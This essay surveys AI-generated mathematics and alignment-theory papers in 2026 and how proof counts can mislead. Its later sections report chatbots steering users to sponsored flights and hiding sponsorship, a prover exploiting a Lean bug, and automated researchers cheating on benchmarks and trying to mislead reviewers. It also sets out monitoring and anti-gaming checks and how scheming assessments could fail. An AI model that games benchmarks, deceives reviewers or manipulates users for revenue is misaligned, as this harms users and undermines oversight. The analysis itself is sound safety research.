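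In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) defends the release as real progress, though he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which computers use to split signals into frequencies. Aaronson gives the new running time as n·(log n)^0.9999999999999, compared with n·log n for the classic method. On any input that a computer could store, this saves less than a billionth of the running time. The result matters because it shows that the transform can be computed faster than n·log n, and the idea behind it might lead to other results. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 cases would find many uses for them, some practical.

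Like the medallists, Aaronson wants to keep understanding at the centre of mathematics, but he treats a proof as the material from which people can gain it. The Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the release, saying that mathematicians did not ask for this work. Aaronson replied by imagining G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician whose unexplained formulas occupied other mathematicians for decades.

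There is already some evidence that experts can learn from the manuscripts. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment from Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer found the trick, and two papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems, 207 and 335. Only someone who knew the trick would have noticed, but this is the sort of connection Tao's essay values. The comments are first reactions, mostly from people who had not had time to read much.

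A proof can also be useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians often prove theorems of the form "if this conjecture is true, then …", and a proof of the conjecture makes all of them unconditional. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta function result does this for many other theorems, and that someone wrote a follow-up paper within days. To use a result this way, people need to understand the statement and trust the proof, but they don't need to follow the argument.

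In alignment theory, too, a developer could rely on a theorem about a training method without following its proof. But when the assumptions fit a real system only approximately, it helps to know where the proof uses each one. A theorem whose proof nobody understands is therefore less useful in alignment than in number theory, where the assumptions either hold or do not.

OpenAI seems to accept that the work is unfinished. It has promised better explanations in future releases and will fund workshops on understanding major AI results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians who advise the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

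### Ranking problems by how often papers mention them

In early December 2026, the LessWrong user djbinder posted a more careful count, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. The author ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, took the 100 most-discussed and checked when each was resolved. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results from several organisations. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

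This count is far better evidence than "722 manuscripts" that something important happened. The mentions come from thousands of mathematicians, most of whom wrote long before the proofs existed and had no stake in how an AI company would look. A company can't add an easy problem to the list. Splitting one solution into five papers or proving a redundant theorem doesn't raise the count either, because a problem leaves the list only once. The list also covers earlier decades, so readers can compare 32 with what people achieved then. No such baseline exists for the number of manuscripts in a release.

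Unlike a raw total, the ranking also provides evidence against some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's release, which covered a different set of problems, Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share as in the AI results above, 78 out of 372.

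The method still has weaknesses. Papers mention some conjectures often because other theorems depend on them, which is a good sign of importance, but they mention others just because they are famous and easy to state. The ranking also has to count only mentions from before a problem was solved, because a new solution attracts a burst of mentions that could lift the problem into the top 100. Someone also has to check that each proof addresses the problem people meant, as the Aletheia study of Erdős problems showed.

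Rewarding people for scoring well on this measure would also weaken it. Researchers could mention their favourite problems more often, and AI systems that write papers could do so thousands of times. Old mentions can't be inflated this way, so a ranking frozen at the end of 2025 would be much harder to manipulate than one that updates every year. But a frozen list slowly becomes outdated as its most tractable problems get solved and new questions arise.

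The AI-ranked list of 500 problems, of which OpenAI's release covers 90, offers weaker protection. Fixing the list in advance would still stop a company from adding easy problems, but an AI ranking of importance may be skewed towards the kinds of problem that models solve, a bias that a ranking from human papers does not have.

Neither list addresses the medallists' objection. Thirty-two solved problems are strong evidence that AI can do difficult mathematics, but they don't show how many people understand the solutions. Still, a ranking of problems measures what mathematicians wanted to know, which is a large part of what they wanted from a solution.

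### Whether alignment theory has such a list

Alignment researchers have published several sets of open problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, sets out five, including how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its reward. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Usman Anwar and colleagues, lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Most of these entries are directions for research. Nobody could prove or disprove "avoid negative side effects", for example, so there is no clear point at which to count it as solved.

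MIRI's research agenda came closer to theory, and one of its topics was reasoning under logical uncertainty. MIRI's researchers then produced logical induction, but whether it solved the problem is a matter of opinion because there was no agreed test for a solution. MIRI was also working through a list it had written itself, so it lacked the main protection that an outside list provides.

A few questions do have a precise form. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, poses one about reversible circuits. Such a circuit turns every string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits and gives different inputs different outputs. Take all inputs that end in n zeros. For n = 10 there are about a million, and in a random circuit about 1,000 of their outputs would also end in ten zeros. It would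 be a very unlikely coincidence if none did. Neyman conjectured that every such coincidence has a reason, in the sense that there should be an efficient program that can confirm a short explanation for every circuit with this property, while for 99% of random circuits the program would accept no explanation.

The center cares about the conjecture because it hopes to find similar explanations for the behaviour of neural networks. A proof or disproof would give its researchers some evidence about whether that plan can work. An AI system could attempt the conjecture now, and a person could check the formal statement against Neyman's in an afternoon. But few people outside the center have a reason to care about the answer, so the conjecture would rank low in a count of mentions.

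Alignment theory is too small a field for counting mentions to work well. The mathematical ranking averages over the habits of a huge number of authors, but in a field with a few hundred papers, one productive group could decide the order by citing itself. A funder could instead ask researchers from rival schools to agree on 50 precise questions and to write down, before anyone attempts them, what each answer would change. The researchers would probably struggle to agree, and a list of questions precise enough to score would leave out much of the conceptual work the field still needs.

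## Liz Lemma, an automated writer of alignment theory papers

Liz Lemma, an automated research assistant, chooses the questions it works on, whereas OpenAI's model attempted questions that mathematicians had already asked. A user gives it a few existing papers, and it returns complete new ones with formal models and theorems. *Automated alignment research abductively*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the system and a batch of its papers on alignment.

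The system's creator used to work in ad targeting at Apple and had been reading about chatbots that show advertising. The creator gave Liz Lemma two papers, one on auctioning sponsored questions and one on incomplete contracts and AI alignment, and mentioned the principal-agent problem (how to get someone acting for you to serve your interests rather than their own). About 30 minutes later, Liz Lemma had written four papers. In a companion post, *The Abductive Frontier*, the creator reports getting around two hundred papers in economics, machine learning and mathematics in a few days. Other people have built faster systems, including two finance professors who, according to Penn State, generated nearly 400 complete papers in roughly 12 hours.

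The creator describes the process as a search for plausible papers near existing ones. To show this, the posts include a map of the papers' text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The generated papers fill the gaps between their sources on this map. But a gap shows only that nobody has written about that combination of ideas. Many of the cone metric papers filled such gaps and were still redundant.

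### Three of the alignment papers

Liz Lemma produced 18 alignment papers from six sets of sources. Five of the titles mention audits, four mention debate and four mention "overlap", so the batch probably contains fewer than 18 separate ideas. The LessWrong post highlights three of the papers.

*Vector-Lagrangian Safe RLHF* extends a method that trains a model to be helpful while keeping harm below a limit. The paper sets a separate limit for each category of harm and calculates a "shadow price" for each limit, roughly how much helpfulness the developer would gain by loosening it slightly. If the shadow price were 5 for medical advice and 0.1 for swearing, loosening the medical limit slightly would gain 50 times as much helpfulness as loosening the swearing limit by the same amount. The mathematics is standard, since optimization textbooks already assign a shadow price to each constraint,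 but the shadow prices could still help a developer who had a good way to measure each kind of harm.

*The Reference-Conditioning Trap* concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one they rejected. DPO rewards the model for favouring the preferred answer more than a fixed reference model does. Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one. Training could improve that ratio by a factor of 50 and still leave the rejected answer twice as likely. The paper offers a diagnostic for when a developer should stop DPO and improve the reference model or the data instead. Someone could test whether the diagnostic predicts when further DPO stops helping.

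*Debate-as-Compliance* models a debate between AI systems in which disagreement triggers an audit by an expert. It derives how often to audit, given the cost of audits and a cap on penalties. Economists have long used such models for tax evasion and pollution. In the simplest one, a cheater gains g and pays F if caught, so audits deter cheating if their probability is at least g/F. A fine of $1 million can deter a company, but it is much less clear what F would be for an AI model.

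### The steering threshold

The LessWrong post looks most closely at *Query Steering in Agentic Search*, one of the four papers on advertising. It models a chatbot that answers a question by searching the web and can choose between two queries. One query is more informative for the user, and the other earns the company more money. The paper's main formula is the "steering threshold":

ΔV(μ) ≤ wΔB

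Here ΔV is how much more the informative query is worth to the user, ΔB is how much more the other query earns, and w is "how much the system cares about monetization". The chatbot steers the user towards the more profitable query when the inequality holds.

For example, suppose someone asks for running shoes, and the profitable query would give the user $1 less value but earn the company an extra 40 cents. If w is 2, wΔB is 80 cents and the chatbot uses the informative query. If w is 3, wΔB is $1.20 and it uses the profitable one.

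The post asks whether the threshold is "true, or useful". Its truth depends on what the chatbot is trying to achieve, and the definition of w suggests a chatbot that maximizes the user's value plus w times the company's revenue. Write V₁ and B₁ for the value and revenue of the informative query, and V₂ and B₂ for those of the profitable one. The chatbot is willing to choose the profitable query exactly when

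V₂ + wB₂ ≥ V₁ + wB₁,

which rearranges to

V₁ − V₂ ≤ w(B₂ − B₁).

Under this formula, called the steering threshold, a chatbot that weighs revenue against the user's interests will choose revenue when revenue weighs more. The formula is correct, and Lean would accept a proof of it, but it restates the assumption about what the chatbot maximizes.

The post also defines a "steering region", 0 < ΔV < wΔB. The strict inequality on the right excludes ties, and the condition ΔV > 0 excludes cases where the profitable query is at least as good for the user, so choosing it does no harm. This is a sensible definition of steering, but again it is not a discovery about chatbots.

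A model like this can contribute more by describing how ΔV varies. Information is worth most to someone who is undecided. Suppose the user is choosing between two pairs of shoes, and the right pair is worth $10 more than the wrong one. The informative query reveals which pair is right and the profitable one reveals nothing. If the user thinks the first pair is right with probability p, then ΔV is $10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. With ΔB = $1 and w = 2, the chatbot steers when p is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, so it exploits only users who have nearly made up their minds.

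If every value of p were equally common, this chatbot would steer 40% of users but cause only 16% of the loss that steering everyone would cause. An auditor who counted only the steered users would get a poor estimate of the harm. This result is more interesting because a reader might not guess it from the assumptions, but it depends on the chatbot making this trade-off.

### What real chatbots do

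Any single act of steering is consistent with the threshold if w is large enough. The formula rules something out only if w stays the same across cases. A chatbot that accepts a $30 loss to the user for an extra $10 in revenue must have a w of at least 3. If the same chatbot refuses a $2 loss to the user for an extra $1 in revenue, its w must be at most 2, so no single w fits both choices.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, collected data of roughly this kind, although their chatbots recommended flights instead of choosing search queries. The system prompt suggested that each model prioritize sponsoring airlines. The model recommended either a cheap flight or a much more expensive sponsored one. Of the 23 models they tested, 18 chose the sponsored flight more than half the time.

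In a follow-up, the team varied the airline's commission from 1% to 20% of the price and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They fitted this equation to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission

The log-odds are positive when the model recommends the sponsored flight more than half the time. If α is 0 and β and γ are positive, this happens when the customer's loss is less than γ/β times the commission, which is the steering threshold with w = γ/β. The equation adds α, a baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the loss and commission.

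The baseline mattered a great deal. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler equation with a single trade-off parameter, and it fitted worse. Most models had a moderate or high baseline and responded more consistently to the customer's cost than to the commission. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, had the highest possible baseline when it reasoned before answering, and a higher commission did not make it more likely to recommend the sponsored flight. Describing it as a chatbot with a large w would suggest that cutting commissions would improve its behaviour, which these data do not support.

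One result does fit the threshold. The models recommended the sponsored flight to privileged customers 64% of the time and to disadvantaged ones 49% of the time. The same extra cost matters less to a richer person, so ΔV is smaller. Two other results don't fit:

- Some customers had enough money only for the cheaper flight. Recommending the other one could not lead to a sale, so there was no extra revenue to gain. The models still recommended it 21% of the time on average.
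- An instruction to serve only the customer should set w to 0 and end the steering. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even with this instruction.

The threshold also covers only one kind of harm. In another experiment, customers asked to book a particular flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. In about 65% of those cases, the models didn't say it was sponsored. A chatbot could choose the best query every time and still mislead people in this way.

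These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current chatbots may behave differently, but a company could run the same kind of test on its own product. To estimate ΔV, it could assign users at random to the two queries and compare what they bought, what they paid and how often they returned it. It could get ΔB from its accounts. The threshold would be useful if a w estimated from flight searches also predicted how the chatbot handled hotels. For instance, a regulator could then limit ΔB and know that no steered query would leave a user worse off by more than w times the limit.

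### Flawed papers with positive expected value

Liz Lemma's creator does not claim to have solved alignment. The LessWrong post says that some of the papers' assumptions don't hold up, some ideas don't translate well and some conclusions don't follow. It argues that the papers still have positive expected value because they may contain work that nobody would otherwise have done.

*The Abductive Frontier* supposes that a generated paper is worth 20% of a human one and concludes that the whole collection is worth about 20 human papers, although 20% of the collection's two hundred papers would be 40. The 20% is also a guess. Even if it were right, the papers' values would add up only if they contained different ideas, and readers would still have to find the good ones. If one paper in 20 were worthwhile and each took three hours to assess, finding a worthwhile one would take about 60 hours.

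Liz Lemma reviews its own papers. All two hundred scored below 70, and the mathematics papers scored lower than those in economics and computer science. The creator took the lower mathematics scores as a sign of a healthy review process, since language models were worse at mathematics. This is weak evidence, because mistakes may be easier to spot in a mathematical proof than in an economic argument, which would lower the mathematics scores even if the papers were equally good. The claim that language models are worse at mathematics also looks dated after AI's mathematical results in the autumn of 2026. Comparing the scores with scores from human experts on the same papers would be a better test.

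The LessWrong post proposes a further filter in which voters would pick the best papers, an annotator would suggest revisions, and a committee would approve the final versions. People or AI systems could fill any of these roles, though the creator thinks some human involvement is necessary for now. The proposal doesn't specify what the voters should look for, so they could check the algebra of the steering threshold in a minute and still disagree about whether it deserved a paper.

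If the voters were AI systems similar to the author, they might miss the same errors. Liz Lemma's own paper *The Independence Premium* is about "correlated blind spots" in AI oversight.

### Theorists who use AI as an assistant

Two agent foundations researchers who work together have been much less impressed with AI as a source of ideas. They try language models about once a day, and reported in 2026 that the models were most useful for finding known facts. The models could often write useful code, and occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. They were almost always useless on anything novel, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

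The two were still testing Claude Fable at the time and had so far found it better mainly at things that earlier models already did fairly well. Another theorist had noticed no significant difference but admitted to having become lazy about testing. These reports are impressions rather than measurements, and they may already be out of date because Anthropic has released newer versions since then.

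*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), posted on LessWrong in October, had a different division of labour. Its author, a researcher in the MATS training programme, supplied the question and wrote the prose. Claude Opus 5.5 helped find and understand earlier work and drafted some of the mathematics, which the author checked and substantially rewrote.

The post treats one agent at different times as separate players and asks when these "time-slices" can trust each other. For example, a student has two days to finish an essay. Working on both days is worth 2, resting on both is worth 1, and working on only one is worth 0. If the student plans to rest on the second day whatever happens on the first, working on the first day is pointless. After resting on the first day, the student also does better to rest on the second. Neither day's self can gain by changing its action alone, although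 the student would do better by changing both. The post calls this a time-slice Nash equilibrium.

The plan fails a stricter test, which requires that no time-slice can gain by deviating alone in any situation, including those that never arise. If the student did work on the first day, which never happens under the plan, the second day's self would do better to work too. By a standard theorem, the one-shot deviation principle, an agent whose plan passes this test cannot gain by changing several actions together. Here the only plan that passes is to work on both days.

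The post proves this theorem for plans that include random choices, and its author says the proof uses the same idea as existing proofs. The author considers only one definition, near the end, original. It describes a "decision point", at which an agent acts for the benefit of the versions of itself in some possible situations but not others. The author hopes this will help explain when an agent can credibly threaten to do something that would hurt itself.

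A theorem count would therefore record one theorem and four lemmas and leave out the part the author thinks is new. The author calls the definition tentative and notes that it doesn't say which groups of situations an agent should act for. The underlying question came from people. An earlier post, *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, defined a time version of Nash equilibrium. It credits the researcher Richard Ngo, who mentored both projects, with significant contributions to its ideas.

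Clark quotes Resolution, the startup that formalized the resolution of singularities in Lean, as saying it has already used its library to extend parts of singular learning theory, the theory of neural networks that motivated the project. This is better evidence than an automated review score, because a faulty or irrelevant library would have been little help. But the report comes from the team itself, and using the library to develop more theory doesn't show that the theory has made any AI system safer.

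People who know the field well disagree about how much such work can achieve. In August 2026 Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky suspected that current human institutions could not align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

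## A model of what happens to the count when proofs become cheap

A theorem can raise the count without helping alignment. Its formal statement may not match what people meant, or the theorem may have no content, repeat a known result, or not bear on the problem. The earlier cases include an example of each.

| Case | What went wrong | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problem 124 | Statement | Find the missing condition in a 1996 paper |
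| CombiBench problem C6 | Content | Try a period of 0 |
| Liz Lemma's steering threshold | Content | Rearrange the definition of what the chatbot maximizes |
| Cone metric spaces | Novelty | Find an ordinary metric that does the same job |
| Bounds on the Gutman index | Relevance | Ask whether chemists need the index |

Lean would accept valid proofs in all five cases. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are different because many of their theorems were new and answered questions mathematicians had asked. The main problems there were choosing which total to quote and treating it as a measure of understanding.

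### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The cases also differ in why the count stopped tracking progress. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its statistical relationship with the goal. (Scott Garrabrant is also the first author of the logical induction paper.)

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for luck. Suppose real progress and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A research group whose score is 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points above average in real progress. A higher score still indicates more real progress on average. Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems roughly fits this model, since the team kept answers that looked correct and most of the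 correct ones turned out to rest on misreadings of the problems. But the model treats noise as unrelated to the goal, whereas misreading a problem often made it easier and so made a correct answer more likely.

The extremal kind occurs when a relationship holds in the ordinary range but fails at extreme values. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, uses basketball as an example. Height helps players, but the tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk. Cone metric spaces are a plausible case. A topic that yields a few theorems a year may be healthy, but one that yields hundreds from a single definition is probably one where authors can reuse a standard proof. The example would fit better with evidence that people chose the topic for its yield. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change can be sudden.

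Causal failures happen when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. OpenAI's release is the clearest example, because the model supplied solutions without the understanding that used to come with them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* tests for a causal failure by checking whether it disappears when you only observe cases where the proxy is high and do nothing to raise it. Mathematicians who had solved several famous problems before AI could do so probably understood them well, so the release counts as causal by this test. It could also count as extremal, because 722 manuscripts in a day is far outside the normal range.

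The kinds can be hard to distinguish using data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to score well with an imperfect automated judge, gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, the judge may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the model then writes longer answers that are no better. In the study's experiments, this would look much like ordinary noise.

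In the adversarial kind, someone else responds to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did something similar when it got some proofs accepted through a bug in Lean, but the breeders knew what the officials wanted, and there is no sign that the prover had a purpose of its own. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional kind hardly seems to be what the original law was about.

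Two cases do not fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, in which optimization causes the relationship between a measure and a goal to collapse. Erdős left out the condition in Problem 124 decades before anyone scored an AI system on it. Bounds on the Gutman index may never have tracked anything chemists needed, in which case there was no relationship to collapse.

### What a theorem costs

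A simple model with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that finding the right definitions for a relevant theorem takes 80 hours and proving it takes p hours. A filler theorem, which is correct but has no bearing on alignment, takes 1 hour to think up and the same p hours to prove. A group that splits 1,000 hours equally between the two kinds produces 500/(80 + p) relevant theorems and 500/(1 + p) filler theorems.

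| Hours per proof (p) | Relevant theorems | Filler theorems | Total | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.2 | 12 | 16 | 25% |
| 1.3 | 6.1 | 217 | 224 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 455 | 461 | 1.4% |

When p falls from 40 hours to 0.1, the count rises about 28-fold but relevant output rises only 1.5-fold. Proving took a third of the time spent on a relevant theorem and nearly all of the time spent on a filler theorem, so faster proofs speed up filler far more. Even if proofs took no time, the group would produce only 6.25 relevant theorems.

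The low values of p are realistic for some problems. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a test of four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. At least one system gave a passing solution to seven of them, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI as saying that ten results on long-standing open problems cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. If an hour of a researcher's time costs $150, then $200 is 1.3 hours, the middle row of the table, and $15 is 0.1 hours. OpenAI's figure seems to leave out attempts on problems the model failed to solve, but filler theorems are presumably much easier to prove than famous open problems.

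### Rewarding the count

So far the group has split its time equally, but rewarding the count would give it a reason to favor filler. When proofs are slow (p = 40), a relevant theorem takes about as long as three filler theorems. When they are quick (p = 0.1), it takes as long as 73. Suppose a funder tries to correct for this by giving ten times as much credit for a relevant theorem. That is more than enough when proofs are slow, but when they are quick, an hour spent on filler still earns about seven times as much credit as an hour spent on relevant theorems.

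If the group cuts the share of its time spent on relevant theorems from a half to a third, it proves about four of them, as many as when proofs were slow, but its total count is 37 times as high. If it cuts that share to a tenth, the count is 50 times as high as at the start, and it proves 70% fewer relevant theorems.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In its basic model, the result depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If the distribution is normal, only the weak form appears. If very large gaps are common enough, then among the highest-scoring cases, a higher score can mean a worse result. In this section's model, harm depends on how people respond. The count exaggerates progress as soon as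 proofs become easier to produce, but relevant output falls below its old level only if the group spends less than about a third of its time on relevant work.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines the extreme case, in which someone with limited resources maximizes a measure that ignores some of what matters. He discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showing that, under fairly mild conditions, everything the measure ignores ends up at its lowest possible level. One of Neth's examples is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. At first this helps, but eventually the department floods journals with variations on the same paper.

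In the model, a group that maximized its count at p = 0.1 would spend 1,000 hours proving 909 filler theorems and no relevant ones, although it could have proved 12 relevant theorems in that time. Neth adds that maximizing a proxy will eventually leave things worse than at the start if some of the good that the proxy neglects was present at the start and no gain in the proxy could make up for losing it. Both conditions hold here if filler is worthless. Neth's theorem concerns the long run, and Neth accepts that a proxy can be useful for a while. A real group would probably stop well before the extreme, because its colleagues would notice.

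### If AI also finds the definitions

The model assumes that AI speeds up proofs but does not shorten the 80 hours of work on definitions. The next table keeps p at 0.1 and the equal split of time, but reduces those 80 hours. The increases are relative to the original group, with p = 40.

| Hours to find the definitions | Relevant theorems | Increase in relevant output | Increase in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
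| 80 | 6.2 | 1.5-fold | 28-fold |
| 40 | 12 | 3-fold | 29-fold |
| 8 | 62 | 15-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 455 | 109-fold | 56-fold |

The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on definitions remaining slow to write. If AI reduced the time per definition to 8 hours, relevant output would rise 15-fold, a large gain for the field even though the count would exaggerate it. At about 3 hours, the two would rise by the same factor, and below that the count would understate progress.

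The count may not become accurate so easily. AI would probably also speed up thinking of filler. If both kinds of preparation became ten times faster, relevant output would rise 15-fold and the count 157-fold. People also have to decide whether a definition is right. If AI drafted one in 8 hours and people then spent 40 hours arguing about whether it captured what they meant, relevant output would rise only 2.5-fold. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) makes a related argument about mathematics, that if formal proofs took no effort, the incentive to prove things would disappear unless people chose which problems were worth formulating.

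### Correct results and a wrong safety assessment

Filler in this model only wastes time. Bowkis and colleagues describe how a large body of research could mislead a developer even if every result in it were correct. They imagine AI agents studying whether their successor is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. The agents' work feeds into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. The developer deploys the successor if that probability is high enough.

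The evidence is hard to combine. In one of their examples, an agent writes ten papers that each give some evidence against scheming, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. As an illustration, suppose the odds start out even and each paper triples the odds that the successor is safe. If the papers were independent, the final odds would be 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher than in the first calculation. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change it.

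A checked proof removes nearly all doubt that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so the remaining doubt is about the assumptions and definitions. If a hundred theorems use the same definition of "corrigible", a flaw in that definition affects all of them.

Such links are harder to find when there are more papers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can share a weakness even when no two of them do. A developer could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgement. Reviewers under pressure to review a lot of work are also more likely to miss mistakes.

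Optimizing for approval affects which mistakes survive. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 that they catch 10% of the time. After review, 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second remain. If training then rewards work that passes review, the agent learns to avoid the errors that people notice and has no reason to avoid the others.

Human research has all these weaknesses to some degree. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in automated research, partly because copies of one model share their training and therefore many blind spots. They do not estimate how often a safety assessment would be wrong. In most fields, later work can correct a mistake, but a developer that trusts a faulty safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the fault.

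### Automated researchers scored on benchmarks

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers work on problems scored by a benchmark rather than a person's opinion. Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, give this as a reason to think such work is comparatively safe to automate. Five agents work on one fault at a time. Each proposes a training method, trains a small model for about 30 minutes, receives a score and tries again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all runs, but the team does not use that number to measure progress and instead reports how well the best method for each fault worked.

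The team used several checks against gaming:

- **Several benchmarks at once.** Each fault has three to five benchmarks, and the score is the geometric mean of the improvements, each measured as a share of the possible improvement. A method that achieves 90% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 60%, but its geometric mean is 0.
- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents never see one further benchmark, and the operating system keeps its data out of their reach.
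- **A capability check.** The evaluator rejects a method if the model becomes clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic problems or following instructions.
- **A description written in advance.** Before training, an agent writes a short paper about its method. The system freezes the paper, so the agent cannot reinterpret its idea to suit the result.
- **Monitors.** One AI monitor reads the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another compares the code with the paper. After each run, a further monitor searches the agents' records for cheating.

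The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which exploits regressional noise. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported method.

The checks have limits. The capability check could miss a fall of about 11 points, and instruction-following scores fell for the best method on all ten faults. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so an agent more intent on high scores might be harder to catch.

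Some of these checks have counterparts in alignment theory. Freezing a formal statement before anyone tries to prove it is similar to freezing the description of a method. But the hidden benchmark tests whether a model's behaviour has really changed, and no automatic test can yet check whether a theorem is relevant.

### Whether surplus theorems do any harm

Someone could reply that filler is harmless if nobody has to read it. In the cost model with an equal split, relevant theorems still rise from four to six, and 455 unread files do not cancel that gain. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) partly support this reply. They argue that posting proofs online does not oblige mathematicians to inspect them, and that a company with an important result should instead send someone to present it at a conference and answer questions. In *Blog posts from 2026* (2026), Asaf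 Karagila describes mathematicians debating whether they need to decipher OpenAI's files or can just move on.

But readers who ignore all the theorems also miss the relevant ones. Suppose it takes half an hour to judge whether a theorem is relevant, and the field has 20 hours for this. When proofs are slow, reviewers can assess all 16 theorems in about 8 hours and find the four relevant ones. When proofs are fast, they have time for only 40 of the 461. If they choose those 40 at random, they find about 0.5 relevant theorems on average, compared with four when proofs are slow.

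If a program discarded 95% of the filler and kept everything relevant, about 29 theorems would remain, and reviewers could read them in under 15 hours. Tao thinks automatic filters could save experts' time by flagging incoherent writing or missing attribution, but does not believe they can replace human referees. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) argues that referees should not have to find basic gaps that authors could have found themselves. Neither approach would screen out a theorem that is clear and correct but irrelevant. If authors benefit from getting past a relevance filter, they will learn to make filler look relevant.

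Rapid proving can do harm even if nobody reads the proofs. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project reaches its potential. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. This affects good problems more than filler, but it could hurt a small field with few precise questions.

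The reply is weakest on misplaced confidence. A developer could cite 500 verified theorems in a safety case even if nobody had read most of them. Ignoring the theorems saves reviewers' time, but then nobody notices if all 500 depend on the same doubtful assumption.

DeMillo and Lipton worry about a related danger, that a hidden flaw in a shared library could spread to everything built on it. In alignment theory, the flaw could be a bad definition of "aligned", and every later theorem that used the definition would inherit the flaw.

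## How Open Philanthropy judged five results in alignment theory in 2016

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, whose main work was then agent foundations. By a staff member's later count, MIRI had put out ten papers on its technical agendas in the previous 15 months. Open Philanthropy had experts study five results closely instead of counting papers, which would have been quick but of little use.

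### Two separate questions

MIRI supplied five papers or results that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly to see what one more researcher might contribute. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction addresses, and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

The count of five was debatable, since Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, regarded two of the papers as halves of one result. MIRI had also proposed a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, the problem of how agents that predict one another can each treat the others' actual behaviour as possible. Soares expected it to impress reviewers more than most of the others, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria for the review.

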